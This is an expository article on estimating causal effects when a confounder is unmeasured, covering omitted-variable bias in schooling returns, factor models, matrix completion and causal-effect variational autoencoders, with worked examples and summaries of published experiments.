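# Substitutes for unobserved confounders learned with factor models and autoencoders

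## Confounding, noisy measurements and latent variables

A confounder is a variable that affects both a treatment and its outcome and so distorts the association between them. Researchers who have measured it can compare treated and untreated people who share the same value of it. If they haven't measured it, the comparison is usually biased, and adding more people to the dataset does not remove the bias. One family of methods in statistics and machine learning tries to estimate the missing confounder for each person from many measured variables that it affected. The methods then adjust for the estimate, which serves as a substitute confounder. In earlier economic work on schooling, *Estimating distributions of treatment effects* used factor models (defined below) to extend matching, the comparison of like with like, to unobserved variables. More recent versions use large-scale matrix factorisation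 and neural networks.

### Ability, schooling and earnings

People who attend college earn more on average than people who do not. Part of that gap is the effect of college, but another part may arise because people with more ability are more likely to attend and would have earned more anyway. Ability is then a confounder, and datasets contain at best an imperfect measure of it, such as a test score.

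Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, set out the problem in its simplest form. Suppose that the logarithm of earnings, y, follows

y = α + βS + γA + u

where S is years of schooling, A is ability and u is everything else. A researcher who leaves A out and regresses y on S alone obtains, on average,

β + γ · cov(A, S) / var(S)

The second term is the bias. It is the effect of ability on earnings times the slope of ability on schooling, so it is zero only if one of the two is zero. In a sample of 1,362 young American men with wages from 1969, Griliches added an IQ score to a regression that held age constant, and the schooling coefficient fell from 0.022 to 0.014. When the regression held work experience constant instead, adding IQ lowered the coefficient from 0.065 to 0.059. The two drops are about the same in absolute size, but the first is 36% and the second is 9%.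 Griliches concluded that a figure for "percentage ability bias" does not carry over from one model or dataset to the next.

An IQ score measures ability imperfectly, however. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) uses the usual decomposition for school tests, in which the score equals ability plus measurement error. Griliches went further and described ability, in the sense that matters for wages, as an unobserved variable that leads people to stay in school, earn more and perhaps score better on tests. He remarked that this variable might equally be energy or motivation. On this view, a test score is a proxy, a measured variable that carries noisy information about an unmeasured confounder.

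### Potential outcomes and the adjustment formula

Let T = 1 for a person who attends college and T = 0 for one who does not. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), their earnings with college, and Y(0), their earnings without it. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the difference between mean earnings if everyone attended college and mean earnings if no one did. We never observe both potential outcomes for the same person, which is why *Causal Inference* (2025) describes causal inference as a missing-data problem.

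Three conditions make the problem solvable when the researcher has measured the confounder U:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome Y equals Y(t) for everyone who received treatment t. As *Semiparametric theory and empirical processes in causal inference* (2015) explains, this rules out effects of one person's treatment on another person's outcome, and also different versions of the treatment under one label.
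- Unconfoundedness, or ignorability: among people with the same U, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes.
- Positivity, or overlap: every treatment value can occur at every value of U.

Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, give everyday examples of how unconfoundedness and positivity can fail. A study of smoking and health violates unconfoundedness if it omits socio-economic status, which affects both smoking and health. A study of personalised advertising violates positivity if some kinds of user always see the advertisement and others never do.

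Under the three conditions, the mean of each potential outcome follows from the adjustment formula:

E[Y(t)] = E[ E(Y | T = t, U) ]

We can split the population into groups with equal U. Within each group, unconfoundedness means that the people with T = t have the same distribution of Y(t) as the whole group, and consistency means that their recorded outcomes equal Y(t). Positivity guarantees that each group contains such people. The outer expectation then averages the group means, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. A plain average of Y among people with T = t wrongly weights each group by its share of those people.

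In an invented example, half the population has high ability, and 80% of these people attend college, compared with 20% of the rest. A low-ability person without college earns $30,000, college adds $10,000 for everyone, and high ability adds $20,000. Graduates then average $56,000 and non-graduates $34,000, a gap of $22,000, although the true effect of college is $10,000. Adjusting for ability gives exactly $10,000.

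If ability is unobserved, we can instead adjust for a test that 80% of high-ability people and 20% of the others pass. With the test result in place of U, the formula gives about $18,800. Most of the bias remains because graduates and non-graduates with the same result still differ in ability. Among those who passed, 94% of the graduates have high ability, compared with only half of the non-graduates. Adjusting for the results of three such tests with independent errors gives about $14,800, and adjusting for ten gives about $10,700. This decline is what makes methods that reconstruct a confounder from many proxies appealing, but it depends on the errors being independent.

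### Identification and estimation

Cai and colleagues distinguish identification, which concerns whether unlimited data would determine the effect, from estimation, which concerns how close one can get to it with n observations. A causal quantity is identified if the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. If an effect is identified, any two worlds that satisfy the assumptions but differ in the effect must also differ in the distribution of their observed data.

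Without U or further assumptions, the causal effect is not identified. Suppose the dataset in the invented example holds only college attendance and earnings. It fits both the world described above, in which college adds $10,000, and a world in which ability plays no part, attendance is as good as random and college adds $22,000. We can always construct the second world by drawing each person's Y(1) from the earnings seen among graduates and Y(0) from the earnings seen among non-graduates. The two worlds produce the same data at any sample size. D'Amour (2019) points out in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* that the adjustment formula remains true in both worlds, but can no longer be computed from observable distributions.

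When a confounder is unmeasured, assumptions have to make up for the missing measurement, and Cai and colleagues prove exactly which assumptions are enough. They consider restrictions on how treatment may depend on covariates and potential outcomes, and on the possible joint distributions of covariates and outcomes. The average treatment effect is identified if and only if any two permitted combinations that imply different mean outcomes also imply different distributions of the observed data. Methods that use a substitute confounder restrict the missing variable and its relation to the measured ones. Whether those restrictions are enough has to be shown mathematically, because good predictions on held-out data do not establish it. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) observes that work with deep latent-variable models usually leaves open whether the estimate would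 reach the correct effect with unlimited data.

### Factor models and low-rank factorisation

A latent variable is one that appears in a model but not in the data. A factor model is a model in which many observed variables are independent of one another once a few latent variables are given. For observed variables x₁, …, x_m and latent z,

p(x₁, …, x_m) = ∫ p(z) p(x₁ | z) ⋯ p(x_m | z) dz

Any correlation among the observed variables therefore has to come from z, which is what makes recovering z conceivable. Ability can't be observed directly, for example, but test scores show that people who do well in one test tend to do well in others. Kallus, Mao and Udell (2018) illustrate this in *Causal Inference with Noisy and Missing Covariates via Matrix Factorization* with a simplified version of Charles Spearman's theory of intelligence, in which marks in classics, mathematics and music are noisy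 combinations of a verbal and a quantitative ability.

In matrix form, let X have one row for each of N people and one column for each of p measurements. Low-rank factorisation approximates it as

X ≈ UVᵀ

where U is N × r, V is p × r and r is much smaller than N or p. Row i of U holds person i's latent values, and row j of V holds the loadings, which are the weights that connect measurement j to them. The singular value decomposition gives the basic solution. It writes X as a sum of rank-one pieces σ_k u_k v_kᵀ in order of size, and the approximation keeps the r largest. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove that no other matrix of rank r comes closer to X in total squared error. Principal component analysis is the same operation after one subtracts each column's mean. It finds the r directions along which the data vary most, which are also the directions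 of the r-dimensional flat surface that lies closest to the data points. The choice of r is a matter of judgement. A common heuristic is to plot the variance of successive components and cut where it drops sharply.

The factors are not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix R, replacing U by UR and V by V(R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged, so the scale and orientation of the latent variables cannot be determined from the data. Kallus and colleagues note that this is harmless for many adjustment methods, including linear regression, because they give the same answer after any invertible linear transformation of U. A harder problem is that the factorisation is chosen to reproduce X. A latent variable that affects many columns will dominate the result even if it is unrelated to the treatment, while a strong confounder that affects only two or three columns may be discarded.

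### Autoencoders

An autoencoder does a similar job but isn't restricted to linear relationships. It is a pair of functions, usually neural networks. The encoder f compresses a person's measurements x into a short code f(x), and the decoder g reconstructs x approximately from the code. Training minimises the average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖² over the dataset. If both functions are linear, the best solution spans the same subspace as principal component analysis, as Bandeira and colleagues note. With nonlinear networks the code can capture curved structure, but the training problem has many local minima, so two runs may reach different solutions.

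The variational autoencoder turns this into a probability model. It begins with a prior p(z) for the latent variable, normally a standard Gaussian. The decoder becomes a distribution p(x | z) over measurements given the latent variable. One would like to choose the decoder that makes the observed data most probable, but this requires an integral over all z that has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder supplies a way round. For each x it outputs a distribution q(z | x), typically a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each latent dimension, as an approximation to the true distribution of z given x. Training then maximises

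E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

summed over the dataset. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction from codes drawn out of q. In the second, KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises codes that stray from the prior. Without this penalty the network could park each person at an isolated point of the latent space, and nearby codes would mean nothing.

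*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this objective by its usual name, the evidence lower bound, because it never exceeds log p(x). It falls short of log p(x) by the divergence between q(z | x) and the true distribution of z given x, so a simple Gaussian encoder may leave a gap that training cannot close. If the decoder treats the measurements as independent given z, as is usual, the variational autoencoder is itself a factor model, with neural networks in place of the linear loadings. Its objective likewise contains no causal quantity.

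### Two data structures

Researchers use factor models and autoencoders on two kinds of dataset, which papers sometimes discuss together. The two kinds differ in which variables contain information about the unobserved confounder U.

The first has a single treatment and many proxies. In the causal graph, arrows run from U to the treatment T, the outcome Y and each covariate X₁, …, X_p, and from T to Y. No arrow leaves the covariates. The college example has this form, with coursework grades as further proxies beside the IQ score. In *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017) fit a variational autoencoder to this graph. In their medical example, socio-economic status affects both the medication a patient can get and the patient's health, and last year's income and place of residence are noisy measurements of that status. They stress that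 treating such proxies as ordinary confounders generally leaves bias, as the single test did above.

The second structure has many treatments and needs no separate proxies. Arrows run from U to each of the causes A₁, …, A_m and to Y, and from each cause to Y. No arrows connect the causes to one another. Wang and Blei (2019) introduced the "deconfounder" for such data in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, using films as their example. Each actor is a possible cause of a film's revenue, and genre is a hidden confounder, because action films feature certain actors and tend to earn more than comedies. Patterns in who appears with whom give indirect evidence of genre. The potential outcome is now a function of the whole cast, with 2^m possible arguments. Twenty actors allow more than a million casts, and positivity requires each cast to be possible in every genre.

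D'Amour distinguishes the two by requiring that a proxy lie downstream of U but have no causal connection with the treatments or the outcome. A coursework grade that employers never see may qualify. If employers see the grade and pay more for it, the grade affects earnings directly and no longer fits the first graph. With a proxy such as test scores, a researcher can infer ability and then ask what happens when college attendance changes while ability is held fixed. In the film example, the evidence about genre is the cast list, which is also what the producer wants to change.

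### Recovery and adjustment

Both structures raise the questions of whether a researcher can recover U from the variables it influenced and whether adjusting for the recovered version gives the causal effect.

Louizos and colleagues prove that if one recovers the joint distribution of the confounder U, the proxies, the treatment and the outcome, the adjustment formula gives the effect. That joint distribution already includes how the outcome varies with U at each treatment value, which is most of what the formula needs. A factor model fitted to the causes alone recovers at most the joint distribution of U and the causes. D'Amour proves that in the many-causes graph even exact knowledge of this distribution leaves the effect undetermined, unless confounding happens to make no difference or the researcher also restricts the form in which the outcome depends on U and the causes.

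## Factorising many noisy covariates: the work of Kallus and colleagues

An unmeasured confounder need do little harm, Kallus and colleagues argue, if the dataset contains enough noisy measurements of it. Their model has a single treatment and many proxies. Each of N people has r latent confounders, which form the vector Uᵢ, and p proxies. Person i's value on proxy j, Xᵢⱼ, is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on UᵢᵀVⱼ, the sum of the person's confounders weighted by the loadings of proxy j. For a test score, the distribution may be a normal curve centred on that sum. For a yes-or-no answer, the sum determines the odds of a yes. Treatment Tᵢ is binary, and the outcome is linear:

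Yᵢ = Uᵢᵀα + τTᵢ + εᵢ

The coefficient τ is the average treatment effect, and in this model the effect is the same for everyone. The model also assumes unconfoundedness given U, so the latent variables behind the proxies must include every confounder.

### How the bias falls as proxies accumulate

The simplest approach is to regress the outcome on the treatment and all the proxies, without estimating U at all. Proposition 1 gives the bias that remains with unlimited people when the noise is additive. This means that X = UVᵀ + W, where the entries of W are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Writing c for E(TU) and Σ for E(UUᵀ), the bias is

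cᵀΣ⁻¹ (VᵀV/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ α / ( E(T²) − cᵀ [(VᵀV/σ²)⁻¹ + Σ]⁻¹ c )

The formula is easier to read with one confounder. Suppose that the treatment is continuous, that treatment and confounder both have mean zero and variance one, and that every loading is one. Then c is simply the correlation ρ between treatment and confounder, and the bias becomes

ρασ² / (σ² + p(1 − ρ²))

With no proxies, this is ρα, the ordinary omitted-variable bias. With many proxies, it falls roughly as 1/p, because averaging p measurements divides the noise variance by p. In the table, α = 1 and σ² = 5, so each proxy is mostly noise.

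| Number of proxies | Bias if ρ = 0.5 | Bias if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

A hundred proxies remove 94% of the bias in the middle column but only 79% in the right-hand column. When the confounder largely determines the treatment, little variation in treatment remains for estimating the effect, and small errors in the measured confounder matter more.

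Kallus and colleagues conclude that the bias vanishes if the norm of V, a measure of its overall size, grows without limit. This condition is sufficient for one confounder but not for several. A thousand tests of verbal ability would make the norm of V very large but give no information about quantitative ability. Information has to accumulate about every confounder, as their later theorem on matrix completion assumes.

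They also prove that knowing the loadings, V, would not help in this setting. A researcher who knew V could estimate each person's confounders by least squares, but adjusting for those estimates would leave exactly the same bias. Factorisation therefore adds little to plain regression when the noise is additive, the data are complete and people far outnumber proxies. It becomes useful when there are nearly as many proxies as people, when entries are missing or when the data are not continuous.

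### Exponential-family matrix completion

To estimate U, Kallus and colleagues use exponential-family matrix completion, a method for filling gaps in a noisy table. The exponential family is a class of distributions that includes the normal, the Bernoulli for yes-or-no data and the Poisson for counts. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a distribution for the entries. Entry Xᵢⱼ has its own parameter Φᵢⱼ, and the matrix of parameters, Φ = UVᵀ, has low rank.
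2. Estimate Φ by minimising

   (Np/|Ω|) · Σ −log P(Xᵢⱼ | Φᵢⱼ) + λ‖Φ‖∗

   where the sum runs over Ω, the set of entries that are present, and |Ω| is their number.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the estimate and keep the left singular vectors whose singular values are not zero. They form a matrix Û with one row per person, which is the substitute confounder.
4. Use Û in place of the covariates in a regression, a matching procedure or a weighting procedure.

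The first term in step 2 is a likelihood loss, which is large when the fitted parameters make the data improbable. It amounts to squared error for normal data and to the loss of a logistic regression for yes-or-no data. The sum omits missing entries. With this term alone, every entry could have its own parameter, and the fit would then carry no information about the missing entries. Penalising the nuclear norm ‖Φ‖∗, the sum of the singular values of Φ, prevents this by pushing small singular values to zero. A larger λ therefore gives a solution of lower rank. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means hiding some entries and seeing which value of λ predicts them best. The procedure does not use the outcome until step 4.

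As with any factorisation, Û can match U only up to an invertible linear transformation. This transformation does not affect τ in a linear regression, because the coefficients on the latent variables change to compensate. It also does not affect propensity scores (estimated probabilities of treatment) from a logistic regression, but it can change those from a decision tree, because a tree splits on one coordinate at a time.

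### From an angle to an error bound

Since linear transformations do no harm, the regression needs only the column space of U, meaning all the variables that one can form as weighted sums of its columns. Kallus and colleagues measure the error of the substitute by an angle between the true and the estimated column spaces. After rescaling both matrices so that their columns are orthogonal and have length one, they define

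∠(U, Û) = √(1 − s²)

where s is the smallest singular value of ÛᵀU. The measure is 0 if the two spaces coincide and 1 if they are orthogonal. With one confounder of mean zero, s is the correlation between its true and estimated values, ignoring the sign.

Theorem 1 converts this angle into an error in the treatment effect. Least squares estimates τ from the part of the treatment that Û does not explain. If Û spans the correct space, that part is unrelated to Uα and the confounding disappears. If the spaces differ slightly, some confounding leaks through, in an amount that is at most proportional to the angle. With high probability,

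|τ̂ − τ| ≤ ( a·r·∠(U, Û) + sd(ε)·N^(−1/4) ) / ( b − 2m·∠(U, Û) )

Here a depends on the sizes of T, U and α, m is the mean of T², and b is the mean square of the part of the treatment that the true confounders do not explain. If b were zero, treatment would be a linear function of the confounders, and no amount of data could separate its effect from theirs. Otherwise the error goes to zero as N grows, provided that r times the angle also goes to zero.

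The bound is loose. In the example with ρ = 0.5, if the estimated confounder has a correlation of 0.99 with the true one, the angle measure is 0.14. The bound then allows an error of 0.60 even with an unlimited number of people, which is more than the bias of 0.50 without any adjustment. If the estimation error is independent noise, the actual bias is about 0.013.

Theorem 2 shows when matrix completion makes the angle small enough. For normally distributed confounders and well-behaved loadings, the error in the treatment effect vanishes if

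r⁵ · max(r, log M) · M log M / |Ω| → 0

where M is the larger of N and p. If no entries are missing and people outnumber covariates, then |Ω| = Np and M = N, so N cancels except inside the logarithms. The condition becomes that r⁵ · max(r, log N) · log N must be small compared with p. It is the number of covariates that has to grow, and adding people is no substitute. The simulations in the same paper include a case with 5 confounders, 1,500 people and 1,450 covariates, for which the ratio is about 115. The theorem therefore can't explain why the method works well there, and Kallus and colleagues put the gap down to a pessimistic bound.

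### The experiments of 2018

The simulated data follow the model exactly. Five independent, normally distributed confounders affect the treatment through a logistic model and the outcome through a linear one, and the true effect is 2. The covariates are either continuous, with noise variance 5, or binary. One series of datasets has 100 to 1,000 covariates and twice as many people. Another has 150 to 1,500 covariates and only 50 more people than covariates. In each of 50 replications, Kallus and colleagues computed five estimates. Three came from ordinary least squares, ridge and lasso regressions on all the covariates. Ridge and lasso penalise large coefficients, and lasso sets many to zero. The fourth estimate adjusted for the factorised substitute, and the fifth adjusted for the true confounders as a benchmark.

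Ordinary least squares did well when there were many continuous covariates and twice as many people as covariates, as Proposition 1 would suggest. When there were nearly as many covariates as people, the substitute beat all three regressions on the raw covariates, and with enough covariates its error came very close to the benchmark. The substitute's advantage was greater with binary covariates. With few covariates it could do badly, because cross-validation chose fewer than five factors. The error did not converge to zero when the number of people rose from 150 to 1,500 with the covariates fixed at 200.

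Treatment depends so strongly on the confounders that nearly half of the simulated people have a treatment probability below 5% or above 95%. The other treatment group therefore contains few people with similar confounders to compare them with. The regression still works because the outcome really is linear, which makes extrapolation safe.

A second set of experiments used the Twins data, which Louizos and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. It covers 11,984 pairs of same-sex twins born in the United States, each weighing less than 2 kg. The treatment is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death in the first year. Because the records include both twins, one can treat their outcomes as the two potential outcomes of a single unit, which gives a known average treatment effect of −2.5 percentage points.

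To create confounding, Kallus and colleagues randomly hid one twin in each pair. The chance of keeping the heavier twin depended on the length of the pregnancy, grouped into ten categories, and ranged from 38% in the shortest category to 98% in the longest. They then hid the pregnancy length and made 5 to 50 copies of it as proxies. In each copy they replaced, on average, half of the entries with random categories. In one version of the experiment they also deleted 30% of all entries.

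With complete data, the substitute improved every adjustment method they tried, including logistic regression and two kinds of matching. With missing entries, it also worked better than filling each gap with the column's most common value. It worked better than multiple imputation too, which fills the gaps several times with plausible random values and averages the results. The gains held even though the noise did not follow the assumed distribution.

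The test uses real outcomes but artificial proxies made to suit the method. Their errors are independent, and they all measure pregnancy length, the one variable that caused the confounding. Each proxy shows the true category 55% of the time and any other given category 5% of the time, so the most frequent value among 50 proxies is almost certainly correct. The dataset's 46 other covariates, on the parents, the pregnancy and the birth, were not used as proxies, so it remains untested how well real proxies of this kind would have recovered pregnancy length.

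### Low rank, informative loadings and linearity

Kallus and colleagues describe the low-rank assumption as unverifiable because researchers see only a noisy version of the matrix, but one can still check whether the assumption is plausible. In *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data*, Agarwal and Singh (2021) examined census data on 722 local economies in the United States. With 13 covariates, such as manufacturing employment and the share of people with a college education, only about five singular values were clearly above zero. The number was still five with 30 covariates. Agarwal and Singh interpret such covariates as approximate repeated measurements of a few underlying quantities.

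A low-rank pattern shows that the covariates overlap, but the confounder may lie partly outside what they share. Agarwal and Singh allow treatment to depend on the remainder and include its size in their error bounds. They also supply confidence intervals, which the 2018 theory lacks, without needing to know the distribution of the noise. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. Even when the noise had as much variance as the covariates, the intervals were only about 10% longer.

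The condition on the loadings is harder to check. Theorem 2 applies only if information about each confounder grows in proportion to the number of covariates, p. Adding hundreds of irrelevant columns raises p without meeting this condition. In *Causal Inference in Possibly Nonlinear Factor Models* (2020, revised October 2026), Feng likewise warns that having many proxies does not guarantee that they are informative. Feng's method tolerates some uninformative proxies, even if the researcher does not know which ones they are.

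Feng also explains why lasso is a poor alternative to factorisation. If p proxies each equal the confounder plus independent noise of the same variance as the confounder, the best prediction of the confounder gives every proxy a weight of 1/(p + 1). These weights are all small but nonzero, whereas lasso keeps a few proxies and discards the rest, so much of the measurement error remains.

The model assumes linearity for both the covariates and the outcome. To relax this assumption for the covariates, Mayer, Josse and colleagues (2020) replaced the matrix factorisation with a variational autoencoder in *MissDeepCausal*. The two methods performed about equally well on covariates simulated from a low-rank linear model. But when the covariates were simulated from a neural network, matrix factorisation failed to recover the confounders, while the autoencoder gave estimates with little or no bias.

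The results differed on a benchmark that combines 25 real covariates from a trial of home visits to infants with simulated nonlinear outcomes, where the true effect is about 4. With no entries missing, linear regression had a mean absolute error of 0.56 with the matrix-factorisation substitute and 0.47 with the best autoencoder version. Mayer and colleagues then switched to a doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model with a model of treatment probability and needs only one of them to be correct. The errors fell to 0.14 for matrix factorisation and 0.16 for the same autoencoder version. On these data, the choice of effect estimator mattered far more than the method used to estimate the latent variable.

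Feng handles nonlinear covariates without a neural network. The method divides the proxies into two blocks and uses one block to find each person's nearest neighbours. If the proxies are informative, these neighbours have similar confounders. Within a small group of neighbours, a curved relationship is nearly straight, so principal component analysis of the other block can capture the remaining differences. A doubly robust estimator then uses the neighbours and the local components.

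Feng applied this to 583 financial firms, 22 of which were connected to Timothy Geithner when news broke in November 2008 that he would become US Treasury Secretary. The proxies were 250 days of earlier stock returns, which may reflect unobserved qualities such as good management. The estimated gain for connected firms ranged from 4.9 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the sample, the number of neighbours and the control variables. An earlier study that compared connected firms with weighted combinations of other firms had estimated a gain of 6 points.

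### Entries that are missing for a reason

In their theory, Kallus and colleagues assume that entries are missing completely at random, so every entry has the same chance of being absent. This is often unrealistic. If doctors order a blood test mainly for patients who look ill, a missing result is evidence about the patient's health. *Causal Matrix Completion* (2021) gives the example of film ratings: people who hate horror films rarely watch them, so the ratings that would reveal their taste most clearly tend to be missing.

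Mayer and colleagues weaken the assumption to "missing at random", which allows the chance of a gap to depend on entries that are present. A doctor may then order the blood test because of a recorded fever, but not because of an unrecorded impression. Their experiments deleted entries completely at random, so they did not test this extension. They left open the harder case, in which gaps depend on unrecorded values. *Causal Matrix Completion* and *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) address that case, but the matrices they complete contain outcomes under different treatments, not proxies for a confounder.

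### Using the distribution of the confounder

When proxies are few, any single estimate of a person's confounder is uncertain. One can instead use the confounder's posterior distribution, the probabilities of its possible values given that person's data. Bennett and Kallus (2019) do this in *Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance* to evaluate a policy, a rule that assigns treatment probabilities based on the proxies. They estimate what the average outcome would be if everyone followed the policy, using data from people whose treatment was not assigned by it.

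When the confounders are fully measured, the standard solution is to weight each person by the probability of their treatment under the policy, divided by its probability in the data. This fails with proxies because treated and untreated people with the same measurements still differ in the confounder. The weights that would correct for this depend on how the confounder affects the outcome, which is unknown. Bennett and Kallus prove that no single set of weights is unbiased for every possible outcome function.

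They instead choose the weights that minimise the worst-case error over a large class of smooth outcome functions. For each person, they draw many values of the confounder from its posterior distribution given the proxies and the treatment. They average over these draws to measure how similar two people are, then find the best weights by solving a quadratic optimisation problem. If the true outcome function belongs to the class, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people.

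In a 2019 simulation by Bennett and Kallus with one confounder, ten proxies and 2,000 people, their method had a typical error of 0.08, compared with 0.40 for ordinary inverse-probability weighting. The bias of ordinary weighting stayed near 0.42 even with a million people. Fitting an outcome model to draws from the same posterior did much worse, with an error of 2.6, even though the model had the correct form. Bennett and Kallus supplied the exact posterior in both the theory and the experiments, so the results show what is possible when it is known. In an application, a factor model or autoencoder would have to estimate the posterior, and its errors would carry over to the final estimate.

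Kottler and Cochran (2026), in *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research*, estimate the posterior as well, under stronger assumptions. They fit a factor model to the proxies and the treatment together, calculate the mean of the confounder given both, and include it in the outcome regression. In the linear model at the start of this section, this works because

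E(Y | X, T) = τT + αᵀE(U | X, T)

The regression has the correct form even though U remains uncertain. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, ordinary regression on three proxies leaves a bias of 0.34 regardless of sample size, whereas this regression leaves no bias if all the variables are normally distributed. The number of proxies no longer has to grow, but the factor model has to be correct.

In their simulations, accuracy improved markedly as the number of proxies per latent variable rose from one to three. The method still performed well when the confounder had a skewed distribution or a quadratic effect on the outcome. With a binary treatment, its estimates were somewhat biased, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 87% of the time.

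Kottler and Cochran then used data on 7,081 emergency visits by people aged 65 or older with chest pain to study whether admission to hospital changes the risk of readmission or death within 30 days. Without adjustment, the risk was 11.3 percentage points higher for admitted patients. Regression on the proxies and demographic variables reduced the difference to 7.4 points, and the latent-variable method gave −2.1 points. They consider a negative effect more clinically plausible, but the 95% interval runs from −19.2 to 10.9 and so includes the regression estimate. One of their proxies, total treatment time, averaged 13.9 hours for patients who went home and 7.1 hours for those admitted, so it may partly result from the admission decision.

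## Recovering the confounder with a variational autoencoder

With matrix factorisation, a researcher has to choose a distribution for the proxies and then fit a separate model for the outcome. The causal effect variational autoencoder, or CEVAE, uses neural networks for both and fits them together. Louizos and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for datasets with many proxies, arguing that almost all observational studies rely on proxies of some kind. Earlier methods with proven guarantees needed either a confounder with a known number of categories or a linear model with normally distributed variables. Socio-economic status, for example, may fit neither. It could be a continuous scale or a set of ranks, and it may have one dimension for wealth and income and another for education and cultural capital.

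CEVAE relies on the fitted networks to handle these matters. Louizos and colleagues acknowledged that there is little theory on when a variational autoencoder will find the true model, but they expected the strong record of neural networks in other fields to make up for this.

### From the causal graph to a set of networks

CEVAE follows the single-treatment graph described earlier. With z for the model's latent variable, x for the proxies, t for the treatment and y for the outcome, their joint distribution is the product of four factors:

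p(z) p(x | z) p(t | z) p(y | t, z)

- p(z) is the prior, which makes the coordinates of z independent standard normal variables. Most of the 2017 experiments used 20 of them.
- p(x | z) is a network that outputs a distribution for each proxy. It treats the proxies as independent given z.
- p(t | z) is a network that outputs the probability of treatment.
- p(y | t, z) consists of two networks, one for treated people and one for untreated people, so the effect can vary with z.

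The outcome factor does not contain x, so anything the proxies reveal about the outcome has to pass through z.

The encoder, q(z | x, t, y), uses the treatment and the outcome as well as the proxies, because all three are evidence about the confounder. In the college example, a graduate with average test scores and very high earnings probably has more ability than the scores suggest. Training maximises

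Σᵢ { E_q[ log p(xᵢ | z) + log p(tᵢ | z) + log p(yᵢ | tᵢ, z) ] − KL( q(z | xᵢ, tᵢ, yᵢ) ‖ p(z) ) }

This is the evidence lower bound from before, with the treatment and outcome added to the variables that the decoder reconstructs.

For a new person, only the proxies are known, but the encoder also needs a treatment and an outcome. Louizos and colleagues therefore add two networks, q(t | x) and q(y | x, t), which predict them. They train these networks alongside the others by adding log q(tᵢ | xᵢ) + log q(yᵢ | xᵢ, tᵢ) to the objective for each person. Estimating the effect for someone with proxies x then takes four steps:

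1. Draw a treatment from q(t | x) and an outcome from q(y | x, t).
2. Put both into the encoder with x, and draw a value of z.
3. Compute the expected outcome at this z with t = 1 and with t = 0, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this 100 times and average the differences.

Averaging over people gives the average treatment effect. The treatment drawn in step 1 serves only to obtain z, and step 3 uses the same z for both treatment values. The result approximates

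∫ [ E(y | t = 1, z) − E(y | t = 0, z) ] p(z | x) dz

An ordinary comparison of treated and untreated people with the same proxies is still biased because it averages the two terms over different distributions, p(z | x, t = 1) and p(z | x, t = 0).

### The experiments of 2017

Two of the four tests used existing benchmarks with no hidden confounder. One came from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), the trial of home visits whose covariates Mayer and colleagues also used. This benchmark covers 747 children and simulates their outcomes from the measured covariates. It omits treated children with non-white mothers, which makes the treated and control groups differ. The table shows average errors over 1,000 sets of simulated outcomes, for children not used in training.

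| Method | Error in individual effects | Error in average effect |
|---|---|---|
| One linear regression | 5.8 | 0.94 |
| Separate linear regressions for treated and untreated children | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| CEVAE | 2.6 | 0.46 |
| Network that balances the two groups | 0.76 | 0.27 |

On one benchmark, CEVAE did slightly worse than a pair of linear regressions. The measured covariates in that benchmark include every confounder, so there was no hidden confounder to recover. On the other benchmark, which concerned job training and employment, CEVAE had the smallest error for the average effect on trainees, 0.03 compared with 0.07 to 0.13 for the other methods, but it was among the worst at choosing whom to train.

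The third test did have a hidden confounder, a binary variable whose only proxy was a noisy continuous measurement. In samples of 1,000 to 30,000 people, CEVAE's error was much smaller than that of logistic regression or an ordinary neural network, neither of which improved with more data. CEVAE did well even in small samples when its z was binary, but it needed more data when z had five continuous dimensions. The confounding in this simulation is slight, though. From the published formulas, the true effect is 97.4 percentage points and the unadjusted difference is 98.6, so a method that ignored confounding would be off by only 1.2 points.

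On the Twins data, Louizos and colleagues hid the length of pregnancy and supplied three noisy copies of it. CEVAE was slightly worse than regression when the copies were accurate and much better when they were poor. Its error stayed low even when the copies were pure noise, so it can't have succeeded by recovering pregnancy length from them, though some of the other 45 covariates may have been informative.

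### When the estimate converges

The proof by Louizos and colleagues assumes that CEVAE recovers the joint distribution but does not establish when it will. Rissanen and Marttinen studied this question in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*. They asked whether the estimated effect approaches the true one as the dataset grows, without requiring z to match the true confounder.

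A CEVAE estimates the causal effect correctly in the simplest case, where one normally distributed confounder affects the treatment, the outcome and two proxies, and every relationship is linear. This model has nine unknown parameters, and the ten variances and covariances of the four observed variables are enough to determine the effect. Rissanen and Marttinen prove that a linear CEVAE with a one-dimensional z is correct in the limit of infinite data if training finds the best solution. In their simulations, a CEVAE with three-layer networks and ten latent dimensions also converged to the right answer, though it was usually slightly less accurate.

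With a binary confounder and two binary proxies, CEVAE's estimate settled on a wrong effect, while the estimate from an exact formula converged to the true one. In four further simulations of this kind, CEVAE came close only once, when the unadjusted comparison was already almost correct. Replacing the normal z with a binary one worked very well on the main dataset, but on some others the training got stuck in poor solutions. CEVAE was meant for cases where the researcher doesn't know what type of variable the confounder is, but these results suggest that the type chosen for z matters.

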